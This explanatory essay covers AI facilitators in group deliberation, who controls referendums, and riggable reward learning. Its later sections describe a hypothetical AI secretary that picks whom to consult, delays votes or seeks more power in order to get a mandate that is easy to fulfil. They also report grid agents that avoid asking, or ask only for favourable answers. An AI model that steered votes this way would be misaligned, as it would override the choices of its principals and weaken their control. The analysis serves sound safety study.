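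Still, the votes in the simulated election are guesses, and sometimes one wrong guess can change the winner. Suppose the system drafts one statement for homes, one for the park and one for the clinic. If it predicts all 99 members' rankings correctly, the majority cycle produces a three-way tie, with every majority at 66 to 33. But if it wrongly predicts that one member of the park bloc prefers homes to the clinic, the clinic's majority over homes shrinks to 65 to 34. The Habermas Machine counts votes by the Schulze method, which resolves a three-way cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, so homes win. A mistake about one person's second choice then decides which plan the members discuss, unless they see all three statements and can overrule the prediction.

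### What did the 2024 experiments find?

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system in 2024 on groups of up to five people in Britain. Participants endorsed its statements more than those of people who acted as mediators. The system also took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were less divided after the process than before.

On some questions, separate groups moved in the same direction. One side may have had better arguments that convinced people in every group, or the machine's statements may have leaned to one side and influenced readers. The researchers tested whether bias in the statements was related to how people's beliefs changed, and found no statistical relationship. This makes a strong effect less likely, but the test could miss a weak one. It could also miss a bias that all the statements shared, because there would be no unbiased statements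 to compare them with.

The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that. Perhaps people who dislike a statement write more useful critiques than people who like it. Some would welcome the extra weight, since a majority can already win the vote, but nobody had decided that the system should give it. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers could deliberately favour minorities by changing how the system counts the predicted rankings. Participants could then see that choice and object to it.

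In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues remain hopeful but list many unsolved problems. The reward model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or whose views were rare in its training data. The original system did nothing to ensure that its candidate statements covered the full range of opinion. Participants might exaggerate their views to influence the result, especially when real political decisions depend on it. With large groups, the system might produce bland statements that everyone can endorse, or include opinions that nobody expressed. Tessler and colleagues therefore treat the machine's statements as proposals for people to discuss, not as binding decisions.

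One remedy would be to show members their predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes. Another would be to build agreement in stages. For example, 1,000 residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would look for common ground at each table, then within groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups, and people could inspect the statements at every stage. However, how residents are assigned to tables might affect the outcome. If 100 residents share an unusual view, they could fill ten tables or be spread one to a table, and their view would probably survive the first stage much more often if they sat together.

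### Who gets the money?

The Habermas Machine keeps participants apart, whereas *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators in live group chats. The 879 participants, in groups of three, allocated $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members privately split a budget among three of the charities, talked for five minutes, and then made their final splits. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the actual donations, which gave everyone a reason to seek agreement.

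In the larger of two experiments, each of 225 groups had one round without AI, one with an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that asked questions when it detected a problem, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement.

| | No AI | Summarising facilitator | Questioning facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion (0 to 100) | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
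| Agreement after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Global Fund for Women's share, compared with no AI | – | 3.8 points lower | 5.5 points lower |
| Messages from members per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Agreement rose by similar amounts in all three conditions, and the differences could easily be due to chance. AI had little room to increase agreement, because more than half of the groups without it ended in complete agreement.

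But the AI did seem to change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led organisations, received a smaller share under both facilitators. Measuring only how well the groups agreed would have missed this change. If an assembly were dividing £9 million among three projects, a shift of 5.5 percentage points would move about £500,000.

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggested that facilitators gave unusual proposals more prominence by repeating them. In one group from the smaller experiment, a member suggested giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to a charity that houses orphans. Another had given the animal charities 50% each and the orphans nothing, but was happy to change. The facilitator repeated both splits. When the first member offered to move to 50% as well, the facilitator proposed the 50/50/0 split to the whole group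 and kept asking until everyone had accepted it. The most extreme opening proposal had become the one that people had to argue against, although all three members preferred animals from the start and might have chosen that split anyway.

This explanation also fits the finding that shares tended to move more for charities on which people's allocations varied more. But it doesn't explain why the women's charity lost money. An unusual proposal can be high or low, so repeating such proposals would lower the average only if most of them were low, or if the facilitators repeated the low ones more often.

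The analysis of individual charities was also exploratory, because the researchers had not designed the experiment to test for these shifts. Nine charities and two facilitators gave them 18 chances to find a difference. Luck alone would not normally produce a result this strong even in 18 attempts, but a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

A facilitator can also set the agenda. In another group, GPT-5 mini opened the discussion with three "reasonable starting options" of its own, and two of the three members answered by naming one of them. It also made a mistake while combining their proposals. One member wrote "go 40-40-20" and explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but GPT-5 mini counted it as 40. Time ran out before anyone corrected the error.

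### Do groups find the right answer more often?

Dividing money among charities has no correct answer, so researchers use hidden-profile tasks to test whether AI improves decisions. In these tasks, one option is best, but group members can discover this only by combining what they know.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Each fact about a city was positive, negative or neutral. Over all 30 facts, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and on those Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2, so everyone started out favouring the wrong city.

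Some groups had an AI facilitator, GPT-4o, which posted a message every 90 seconds. Others had a human facilitator, a single reminder to share information, or no help. The AI groups mentioned about three more facts than the groups without help. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the AI groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help. Fewer of the AI groups chose Eldoron (23%, compared with 31%), though that difference could be due to chance.

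Missing facts were only part of the problem. If the AI groups had added up the points they mentioned for and against each city, 63% would have chosen Eldoron. Their choices were more closely related to what they said about Myloria than about Eldoron, perhaps because members paid most attention to the city they had initially preferred.

A later experiment had a much better result. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Groups had no AI, one AI facilitator whose messages everyone saw, or a private AI facilitator for each member. The AI read the chat and sent a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a counter-argument when it judged that this would help. It was not told which candidate was best. Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly, compared with 26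 of 46 (56.5%) with each kind of AI.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why AI helped in one and not the other:

- **Starting opinions.** In the hiring task, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so one of the three already favoured the right one. Members who disagree have more reason to compare notes than members who all favour the same wrong city.
- **The rule for choosing.** Participants in the hiring task knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and the AI's summaries counted these ratings. The groups choosing a city had to judge how much each fact mattered.
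- **The facilitator.** The hiring study used a newer model, GPT-5, which chose when to speak and argued against early agreement.

No experiment has changed these one at a time, so it is not clear which of them mattered.

Part of the improvement may also come from greater agreement rather than better judgement. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and AI made groups much more likely to vote unanimously. In 19 groups, nobody had enough information after the discussion to work out who was best. Six of the 11 such groups with AI still voted unanimously for the best candidate, whether by luck or for some other reason, compared with one of the eight without AI.

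Groups with private facilitators also weren't better informed. In 13 of these 46 groups, at least two members had enough information to identify the best candidate, compared with 18 groups without AI and 23 with the shared facilitator. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the shared facilitator helped people pool what they knew, while the private ones mainly helped them agree. Help with reaching agreement might matter less in an assembly that decides by majority, because it doesn't need every member's vote.

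The counter-arguments also give the AI a chance to steer the group, because to challenge an emerging agreement it has to choose a rival option to argue for. If the assembly is about to settle on the park, the secretary can argue for homes or for the clinic, and whichever it picks gets a second hearing.

### Can AI help before the discussion starts?

A city could also use AI to prepare members and then leave the discussion to them. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. It asked what they thought, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated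 video.

The chatbot improved the discussions that followed. About 62% of its groups scored higher than the median video group on a standard measure of how well people justify their views and respect each other's. The written questions made no detectable difference. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The language model that scored the discussions was the same one that had questioned the participants. Its scores might therefore have been biased towards a style it had encouraged, although the researchers checked them against another model and human readers.

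The chatbot also led more people to change their ratings early, but it did not make the overall changes larger. Before the discussion, 30% of chatbot users changed their rating, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. Over the whole experiment, chatbot users shifted by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale and video watchers by 0.79, in similar directions. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. Their evidence is better than an unchanged level of agreement would be, because they compared the direction of the shifts as well as their size.

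Members' opinions also moved closer together during the discussion, somewhat more so in the chatbot groups than in the others. Better discussion and closer agreement don't show that a group chose a better policy, and this experiment had no correct answer to compare the groups' choices with.

### Whose opinions survive a summary?

A summary matters more when nobody could read all the comments behind it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarized 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten public questions. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a separate model on 3,600 sets of human judgements and tested it on another 900. Among other things, this model estimated how well a summary represented each person's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

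The researchers then collected 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. The summaries did a worse job of representing people who said yes than of representing everyone else. On tariffs, the gap reached 0.08 for some models, slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. On the question of how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was only about 0.02. The scoring model agrees only moderately with human judges, so the smaller gap deserves some caution.

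The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as one from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. Most models represented these less well too, with an average gap of 0.03 to 0.04. The gap almost disappeared for opinions picked at random.

Surprisingly, few of the people who felt alone in their views had written rare arguments. Many had written something quite common, often hesitantly, while people with rare arguments often didn't realise they were rare. A secretary that asked members whether it had overlooked a minority view would therefore miss many unusual views.

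The order in which the models read the opinions made no meaningful difference, even though the paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings. The summaries improved as the models read more opinions, but only up to about 100.

These results appear to contradict the charity experiment, where facilitators seemed to give unusual proposals too much attention. Group size may explain the difference. In a three-person chat, one person's proposal is a third of the material, and a facilitator that repeats everyone's proposals will include it. A summary of 1,000 comments can easily leave the same proposal out. In the assembly, a summary would be unlikely to omit the view of the 33-member clinic bloc, but it might omit a warning from two members who remember that the depot floods.

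The researchers measured the quality of summaries, not their effect on decisions. An omission does no harm if members have already heard the missing point in person, but it matters much more if officials or later speakers rely on the summary alone.

### Feeling included and having influence

When the charity experiment compared discussions with and without an AI facilitator, participants clearly preferred having one, and many of those who did said it made the discussion more inclusive. The other evidence does not support this. With a facilitator, members spoke about as unequally as without one, wrote slightly fewer messages, and gave no higher ratings of how well others had heard them. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That phrase may be a little too strong, because counting messages doesn't show whose ideas the group adopted. A facilitator that repeats a quiet member's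 only suggestion could give that member more influence without making them speak more.

People are also poor judges of whether their group decided well. In the city experiment, groups in every condition rated their own performance highly, although fewer than a third chose the best city. After using the Habermas Machine, participants said they had usually affected the final statement and had almost never felt unwanted pressure. They may well have been right about their effect, since the first statements did reflect the balance of opinion in the group. But people can't report pressure they don't notice, and nobody in the charity chats could have seen that groups with a facilitator were giving less to one charity on average.

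This is a problem if cities or suppliers choose a facilitator by asking people which one they liked. In the smaller charity experiment, participants preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku. Gemini and GPT each wrote around five times as many words as the three members combined, while Haiku wrote less than twice as many.

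## What if the AI decides when and whom to consult?

A mediator or summary can influence only a group that somebody has brought together. An AI that promises to obey every vote might also decide which votes take place, and political leaders have used that power for more than two centuries. Whoever calls a vote may control six things:

1. Whether to ask at all.
2. When to ask.
3. What to ask, including how many issues to combine in one question.
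4. Whom to ask.
5. Whether the answer binds anybody.
6. Whether to ask again.

Ohio shows how much the timing of a vote can matter. In early 2023, campaigners petitioned for a November vote on protecting abortion rights in the state constitution. *Direct Democracy Backsliding* (Matsusaka, 2023) describes how the legislature then called an August vote on raising the share needed to pass an amendment from 50% to 60%. One of its sponsors said this was "100% about keeping a radical, pro-abortion amendment out". Voters rejected the higher threshold, and in November the abortion amendment won with about 57%, too little to have passed under the 60% rule. Ohio may be unusual, though. State legislatures have often tried to restrict public votes since 1960, but Matsusaka found little evidence that they generally did so to get particular policies.

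The choice of voters can matter just as much. Suppose 45% of a city's residents support a plan. A random sample of 99 residents will have a majority in favour about 16% of the time. If the secretary can dismiss one sample and draw another, it has an even chance of finding a favourable assembly within four draws, and a more than 80% chance within ten. Each sample is random and each vote is honest, so nobody would notice without a record of the dismissed assemblies. The secretary could also ask only the people who live next to the depot, who may oppose homes that the rest of the city wants. There are reasonable arguments for asking either group.

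### Votes that rulers won and lost

In December 1851 Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the elected president of France, dissolved parliament by force because the constitution barred him from a second consecutive term. Less than three weeks later, he asked French men to vote to maintain his authority and let him write a new constitution. He restored the vote to about three million men who had lost it the year before, and won easily. In 1980 General Augusto Pinochet, who had seized power in Chile, gave voters a month's notice of a vote on a constitution that would keep him in office for most of the decade, and officials counted blank ballots as "yes".

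Rulers have also lost such votes. The same Chilean constitution required a later vote on whether the military's candidate should rule for another eight years, and Pinochet, the candidate, lost it in 1988. In 1969 Charles de Gaulle, the French president, called a referendum on regional government and the Senate. He said he would resign if it failed, and he resigned when it did.

| | France, 1851 | Chile, 1980 | Chile, 1988 | France, 1969 |
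|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted "yes" | 92% | 67% | 44% | 48% |
| Voter rolls | All adult men, but soldiers voted in open registers | None, because the regime had destroyed them | New register of over 7 million people | Regular electoral roll |
| Opposition | Leaders arrested, newspapers closed | Parties banned, almost no television access | 15 minutes of television a night for about four weeks | Free to campaign, though the government influenced state television |
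| Count | Run by the new regime | Run by the regime | Checked by the opposition's own count | Open to opposition scrutiny |
| If "no" won | A promise to hand power to a new assembly, which nobody could enforce | Military rule would continue | An open presidential election | An ordinary presidential election |

These conditions changed together, so four cases are not enough to tell which mattered most. The fallback was probably important, for the same reason as in Oregon's school budget votes. In 1980 a Chilean who wanted Pinochet to leave could not achieve that by voting "no", but in 1988 a "no" vote led to an election. French voters in 1969 also knew that a former prime minister, Georges Pompidou, was ready to replace de Gaulle.

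Swissinfo argues that referendums in dictatorships cannot be fair, because people need a free press and freedom of assembly to form their opinions. Chile's 1988 referendum fell short of that standard, but voters still used it to remove a dictator. A flawed vote can restrain the person who called it if that person can lose and cannot hide the result.

### How often does the caller win?

Silagadze and Gherghina's *Referendum Policies across Political Systems* compares 620 national referendums held in Europe between 1793 and 2017. It leaves out Switzerland, which held about as many as all the other countries combined.

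| Government | Referendums | Passed | Started by citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | 103 | 94% | 0% |
| In transition | 82 | 79% | 13% |
| Democratic | 435 | 48% | 47% |

The difference partly reflects who started the votes. Citizens started nearly half of those in democracies, often because they wanted something the government opposed. Some proposals also failed only because too few people voted. *The World of Referendums* (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2025 the Italian government asked people to stay at home during five referendums started by citizens. All five failed because turnout was too low, although most voters said yes.

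Votes that governments propose or that constitutions require allow a better comparison. Elkins and Hudson found in *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective* that voters almost never reject a whole new constitution but reject almost 40% of amendments. They suggest that leaders tend to call a vote only when they are reasonably sure of winning.

This selection can make a government look much more popular than it is. Suppose a government has 100 proposals, and a majority of voters would support 50 of them. If it can predict each result correctly nine times in ten, it will expect to win 50 votes and actually win 45 of them. If it calls only those 50 votes, it wins 90% of them even though the public opposes half its programme. The votes barely restrain the government if it can carry out the other 50 proposals without asking, but if each proposal needs a vote, it has to drop those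 50 or risk losing.

Elected leaders often misjudge how a vote will go, or call one for reasons other than expecting to win. Australia's federal governments have put 45 constitutional changes to the people and won eight, while its state governments have won nine of 12, according to Kildea (2025). Federal proposals attract more scrutiny and stronger opposition. Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, put four measures on the ballot in 2005 to get around a hostile legislature. All four lost by more than seven points, according to Lubbock's *On Their Own Initiative* (2012). Ecuador's leaders put four questions to voters in November 2025 and lost every one.

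An AI secretary that forecast votes better than these leaders did, perhaps by simulating an election as the Habermas Machine does, could avoid most such defeats by not consulting anyone when it expected to lose. But better forecasts would not weaken a rule like the one that required Pinochet to hold the 1988 vote even if he expected to lose.

### Votes on the caller's own power

In Silagadze and Gherghina's data, 85% of referendums under authoritarian governments concerned constitutions, political systems and other domestic rules, compared with 45% in democracies. Many leaders have used such votes to stay in office. The Venice Commission's *Report on Term-Limits Part I* describes referendums to abolish presidential term limits as "particularly dangerous" because the incumbent usually calls them, directly or indirectly.

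Referendums that would let leaders stay in office longer do not always pass. Welp and Whitehead's *Referendums about Presidential Mandates* lists Latin American votes since 1990 that affected presidents' terms. Voters approved re-election in Peru in 1993, Ecuador in 1994 and Venezuela in 2009, but rejected it in Panama in 1998, Venezuela in 2007 and Bolivia in 2016. In September 2025 Guinea's military rulers reported an 89% vote for a constitution that let their leader stay on. A month later, voters in Nauru, a Pacific island state, refused to extend parliament's term from three years to four.

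A president may be able to get around a term limit after losing a referendum, or by calling a vote that is never held. In 2017 a Bolivian court let President Evo Morales run again, although voters had rejected this the year before. Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, called a public consultation in 1993 that polls said he would win, then cancelled it after the opposition agreed to let him stand again. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, found 60 attempts since 2000 to get around term limits, with or without a public vote. None of the leaders ignored the constitution outright. Amending it worked in 25 of 40 attempts, asking a court to reinterpret it worked in five of six, and adopting a new constitution and restarting the count of terms worked all five times.

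Some leaders present a request for more power as the public's idea. In 2015, with encouragement from prominent members of the ruling party, 3.6 million Rwandans signed petitions to let President Paul Kagame run again, and 98.9% of voters then agreed. Kagame said nothing before the vote about wanting to stay in office, and afterward he described running again as a reluctant response to the people's will. He was popular, so the petitions may have reflected what many people wanted, but they do not show that the idea came from the public.

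### When is it fair to ask again?

Ireland voted twice on two European Union treaties, Nice and Lisbon.

| Vote | Yes | No | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, 2001 | 453,000 | 529,000 | 35% |
| Nice, 2002 | 906,000 | 535,000 | 49% |
| Lisbon, 2008 | 752,000 | 862,000 | 53% |
| Lisbon, 2009 | 1,214,000 | 595,000 | 59% |

Critics objected that a "yes" would have settled the matter, while a "no" led to another vote. This gives whoever calls the votes a large advantage. A proposal with a 40% chance of passing each time has an 87% chance of passing at least once in four votes, assuming that one result doesn't affect the next.

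The government's defenders replied that it had responded to voters' objections. The text of each treaty stayed the same, but before the second Nice vote the government added a constitutional ban on joining a common EU defence without another referendum. Before the second Lisbon vote, it obtained assurances on tax, military neutrality and abortion, and a promise that every country would keep its member of the European Commission.

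The vote totals suggest that the two reversals happened in different ways. The number of "no" votes on Nice hardly changed, so the second result probably came mostly from people who hadn't voted the first time. On Lisbon, the "no" side lost more than a quarter of a million votes. The assurances may have persuaded some people, but the financial crisis also hit Ireland between the votes and probably made EU membership look more valuable.

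Sometimes the change between votes is clearer. In 2021 Swiss voters rejected an electronic identity system that relied on private companies, partly because of concerns about privacy and public control. The government then proposed a system run mostly by the state, and 50.4% of voters approved it in 2025. In Venezuela, by contrast, voters rejected a package of 69 constitutional changes in 2007, including one that let President Hugo Chávez keep running. The 2009 proposal dropped the rest of the package and also lifted term limits for other elected officials, but it still let Chávez keep running. Whether a change justifies a second vote therefore depends on whether it addresses people's reasons for voting no, and someone other than whoever calls the vote needs to judge that.

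Repetition can also lead whoever calls the vote to ask for less. In the model behind the Oregon study by Ladha and colleagues, officials do not know who will turn out, so they do best by starting with a high budget that may fail and lowering it after each defeat. Every district in the study whose first budget failed eventually passed one, 25 of them on the second attempt, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Voters in the model never reject a budget in the hope of a lower one, though real voters might.

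Voters also don't always give in when a question is put to them again. In 2025 the Swiss canton of St. Gallen voted for the fourth time on longer shop opening hours. Support was 35.2%, down from 36.5% in 2010.

### What the Venice Commission requires

The Venice Commission, a group of legal experts, advises the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. It began revising its referendum rules because most of the recent votes that worried it aimed at "concentrating powers and reducing democratic control by parliament". The resulting *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) is only advisory, but PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, notes that the European Court of Human Rights refers to the Commission's codes in its judgments.

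| The caller's choice | What the code requires | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to ask | A legal basis for the vote, and every vote the law demands | Whether to call an optional vote |
| When | At least four weeks' notice, preferably much more | Which month suits the caller |
| What | A clear, neutral question on related matters, with wording approved by an impartial body | The subject |
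| Whom | A public, regularly updated voter register | How to choose a sample |
| Effect | A law that states it in advance | Whether to follow an advisory result |
| Again | No adopting a rejected text without another vote for a set period | Whether to hold that second vote |

Under the code, governments should also not change the basic rules during the year before a vote or spend public money on campaigning. Voters must receive both sides' arguments, and an independent body must be able to annul the result if irregularities may have affected it.

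Tunisia's 2022 vote on a new constitution failed several of these tests. Two months beforehand, the Commission complained that the vote had no clear rules and that nobody had published the text, as The Maghreb Times' *Tunisia the organization of a credible constitutional referendum is not realistic* reports. President Kaïs Saïed held the vote anyway, and officials reported that about 95% had voted yes.

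### An AI that asks for more power

Suppose the secretary asks the assembly to let it approve any spending below £50,000 without a vote. This could be sensible, because 99 people should not have to meet about every broken window. But the secretary would be in the same position as a president who asks for another term. It might know how each member would vote, and it could wait to ask until they were tired of small decisions.

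If the city followed the Venice Commission's code, an impartial body would approve the question, members would have at least a month to consider it, and the city's rules would state the effect of each answer. If members said no, the secretary could not get the same power by relabelling purchases as maintenance, just as Morales should not have been able to get from a court what voters had refused. The city would need its own rule on who sits in the assembly, because the code does not cover citizens' assemblies.

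Two further problems are more serious for an AI than for most governments. National referendums are expensive, so governments are reluctant to repeat them, but the secretary could ask 99 people again every week at almost no cost. And if only the secretary can call votes, members who regret giving it a power cannot take it back. Each "yes" also removes some decisions from the assembly, so members have fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong.

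Welp and Lissidini argue in their work on Bolivia that referendums limit leaders best when the law requires them or citizens start them. For the assembly, this would mean a fixed list of decisions that always need a vote, including any change to the secretary's powers, and a right for members to call votes themselves. Even then, a petition might not be independent of the AI. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes how AI could draft a proposal, find sympathetic voters and organise signature collection in days instead of years. A secretary with these abilities could influence which votes members start by helping with some petitions and not others.

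### Who controlled the AI companies' consultations?

Several AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave.

| Consultation | Who chose the question | Who took part | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project; participants could propose rules | About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules, and later added one principle, on disability rights, to those for its main models |
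| Meta, 2023 | Meta, working with a Stanford University research group | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Advice to Meta |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | More than 1,000 people from several countries | OpenAI chose which suggestions to adopt in its published rules for models |

In each case the company, sometimes with a partner it had chosen, decided whether to ask, whom to ask and what to do with the answer. People in most countries had no say, although they use the same models. The consultations covered how models should behave, but not whether the company should be the one to decide.

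Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations still compare well with some run by governments. In a 2025 survey with no legal basis, Hungary's government asked the public whether Ukraine should join the European Union. It reported that 95% had said no, but nobody outside the government could verify the figure. The prime minister, Viktor Orbán, used it in arguments with the EU. The two companies published data from their consultations, and neither presented the answers as a binding vote.

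A company's promise to obey a vote can also mean little. From 2009 Facebook, now Meta, let users vote on changes to its policies, and promised to obey the result if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 it held a vote on a set of changes that would end this system. About 88% of voters were against, but only about 670,000 of roughly a billion users had voted, so the result was not binding and Facebook ended the system. The Venice Commission's code advises against such turnout thresholds.

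## Would an AI that follows votes have a reason to influence them?

Presidents who called votes on their own terms of office wanted a particular answer. An AI trained only to carry out what voters choose can have a similar motive, even if it has no opinion about parks or clinics. If training rewards it for how fully it achieves the voters' choice, it has a reason to steer them toward options that are easier to achieve.

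Suppose the choice for the depot has narrowed to a park or a clinic. If people choose the park, the secretary can deliver all of it and scores 10. If they choose the clinic, the secretary can achieve little because money and doctors are hard to find, so it scores 1. It gets nothing for building a park that nobody asked for, but it scores much higher if people ask for a park than if they ask for a clinic.

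*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when an agent in this position gains by interfering. A reward function is a rule that scores everything that might happen, and so defines the agent's goal. Developers usually settle it before they train the agent to maximise it. The paper considers an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it, so its actions can affect which goal it ends up with.

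### Asking the assembly or the whole city

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1, and accepts the answer. In the depot version, the secretary can ask the assembly or hold a referendum, and it takes its mandate from whichever it chooses. The secretary's gain from this choice depends on how the assembly's answer is related to the referendum's.

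| What the secretary believes | Expected score if it asks the assembly | Expected score if it holds a referendum | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bodies want the same thing, with even odds of a park or a clinic | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each body has even odds of either answer, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The assembly wants a park and the wider city wants a clinic | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

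If the bodies always agree, there is a fact about what people want, which the secretary can learn by asking either body but cannot change.

If the answers are independent, the secretary has an even chance of a park whichever body it asks, so it can't make the easier mandate more likely by choosing whom to ask. But the two bodies disagree half the time, and then the mandate depends on which one the secretary happened to ask.

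If the secretary knows that the people it could ask disagree, it can choose its own mandate by choosing whom to ask, as rulers have done by picking a favourable electorate. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this is not really learning.

### The definitions in symbols

The formal definitions use five symbols:

- h is a history, a complete record of what the AI did and observed.
- π is a policy, the AI's rule for choosing its actions.
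- μ is an environment, which includes how each body would vote if asked.
- ξ is the AI's prior, meaning how likely it thinks each environment is at the start.
- ρ is the learning process. It gives the probability that the AI's reward function is R after history h, written P(R | h, ρ).

The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η that assigns goals to environments, without regard to what the AI does, such that for every R and h:

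P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ), summing over all environments μ.

In words, the AI's actions can teach it which environment it is in, and they affect its goal in no other way.

The case of independent answers fails this test. In one possible environment, the assembly wants a park and a referendum would favour a clinic. If the secretary asks the assembly and hears "park", it becomes certain that its goal is a park. This environment is still possible at that point, so η must assign a park to it. By the same reasoning, if the secretary instead holds a referendum and hears "clinic", η must assign a clinic to this environment, but no rule can assign it both goals.

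Unriggability is a weaker condition about averages. Let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history g, the following sum is the same for every policy π:

Σ P(h | g, π, ξ) × e(h), summing over all complete histories h.

A process is riggable if the AI's actions from that point on can change the goal it will have on average.

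### How better forecasts create the incentive

The condition has to hold from every partial history, which matters when an AI can predict votes. The following extension of the example does not come from Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose the two bodies' answers are still independent, but the secretary can forecast both before it decides whom to ask. The four possible combinations of answers are equally likely. In three of them, at least one body wants a park, so the secretary asks one that does and scores 10. In the fourth, both want a clinic and it scores 1. Its expected score is therefore (10 + 10 + 10 + 1) / 4 = 7.75, compared with 5.5 without the forecast.

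The voters, the rules and the secretary's rewards are the same as before, so better prediction alone has created the incentive and raised the chance of a park mandate from 50% to 75%. Even if each forecast is right only 80% of the time, the chance of a park is 65% and the expected score is 6.85. More choice also helps the secretary, which would get a park mandate 94% of the time with perfect forecasts for four independent bodies instead of two.

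Forecasting lets the secretary know that the bodies disagree before it makes a choice that settles the mandate, which makes the process riggable under the definition. A process that was unriggable for one AI can therefore become riggable when the city replaces that AI with a better forecaster. The secretary doesn't have to persuade or mislead anybody to exploit it.

### What simple agents learned to do

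Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid containing a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. An agent with the banker's goal received a reward of 10 for taking the money, and an agent with the doctor's goal received 1 for taking the stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared ordinary agents, which adopted the goal named by the first parent they visited, with agents whose goal was whichever one the mother would name if asked.

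| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent did | Its score by its own count | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the agent that followed what the mother would say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Visited nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, even odds | Visited the father, who was closer, and did as he said | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

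In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, so it learns nothing by visiting her. It visits her anyway because only an actual answer gives it the goal on which it can score highest. A secretary with the same incentive would hold votes whose results it already knew.

The second row is more worrying because the agent avoids asking. An agent that has asked nobody gives each goal half weight, and half of the banker's 10 is more than all of the doctor's 1. A secretary in this position would put off the vote and start planting trees.

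A riggable process can also make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. If visiting the mother took away a point whichever career the child took up, the child would still go to her, because it would get 9 points from her and only 1 from the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of waste under some reassignment of the rewards, and that no unriggable process can. These agents had only 36 possible states, so they illustrate the incentive but provide little evidence of how often a larger system would act on it.

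### Even odds are not enough

An agent can reverse what it is supposed to learn even when the process is unriggable. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it gets the point for losing instead. The process is unriggable because the chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white win is 50% with or without the swap. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

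An AI could do the same to a vote by switching the labels on two ballot boxes. If each plan had an even chance of being chosen before the switch, it would still have one afterwards, but the city would always get the plan that fewer people voted for.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, they can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average goal after every history, so the same policy is best for both.

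This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the goals in the constructed process can be strange. In one such construction, for two bodies whose answers are independent, the goal is one and a half times the park score minus half the clinic score if both bodies want a park. If they disagree, the goal is half the park score plus half the clinic score. An AI can therefore pass the test for unriggability while behaving as if it had learned a goal that no voter chose.

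### Following the vote that would have happened

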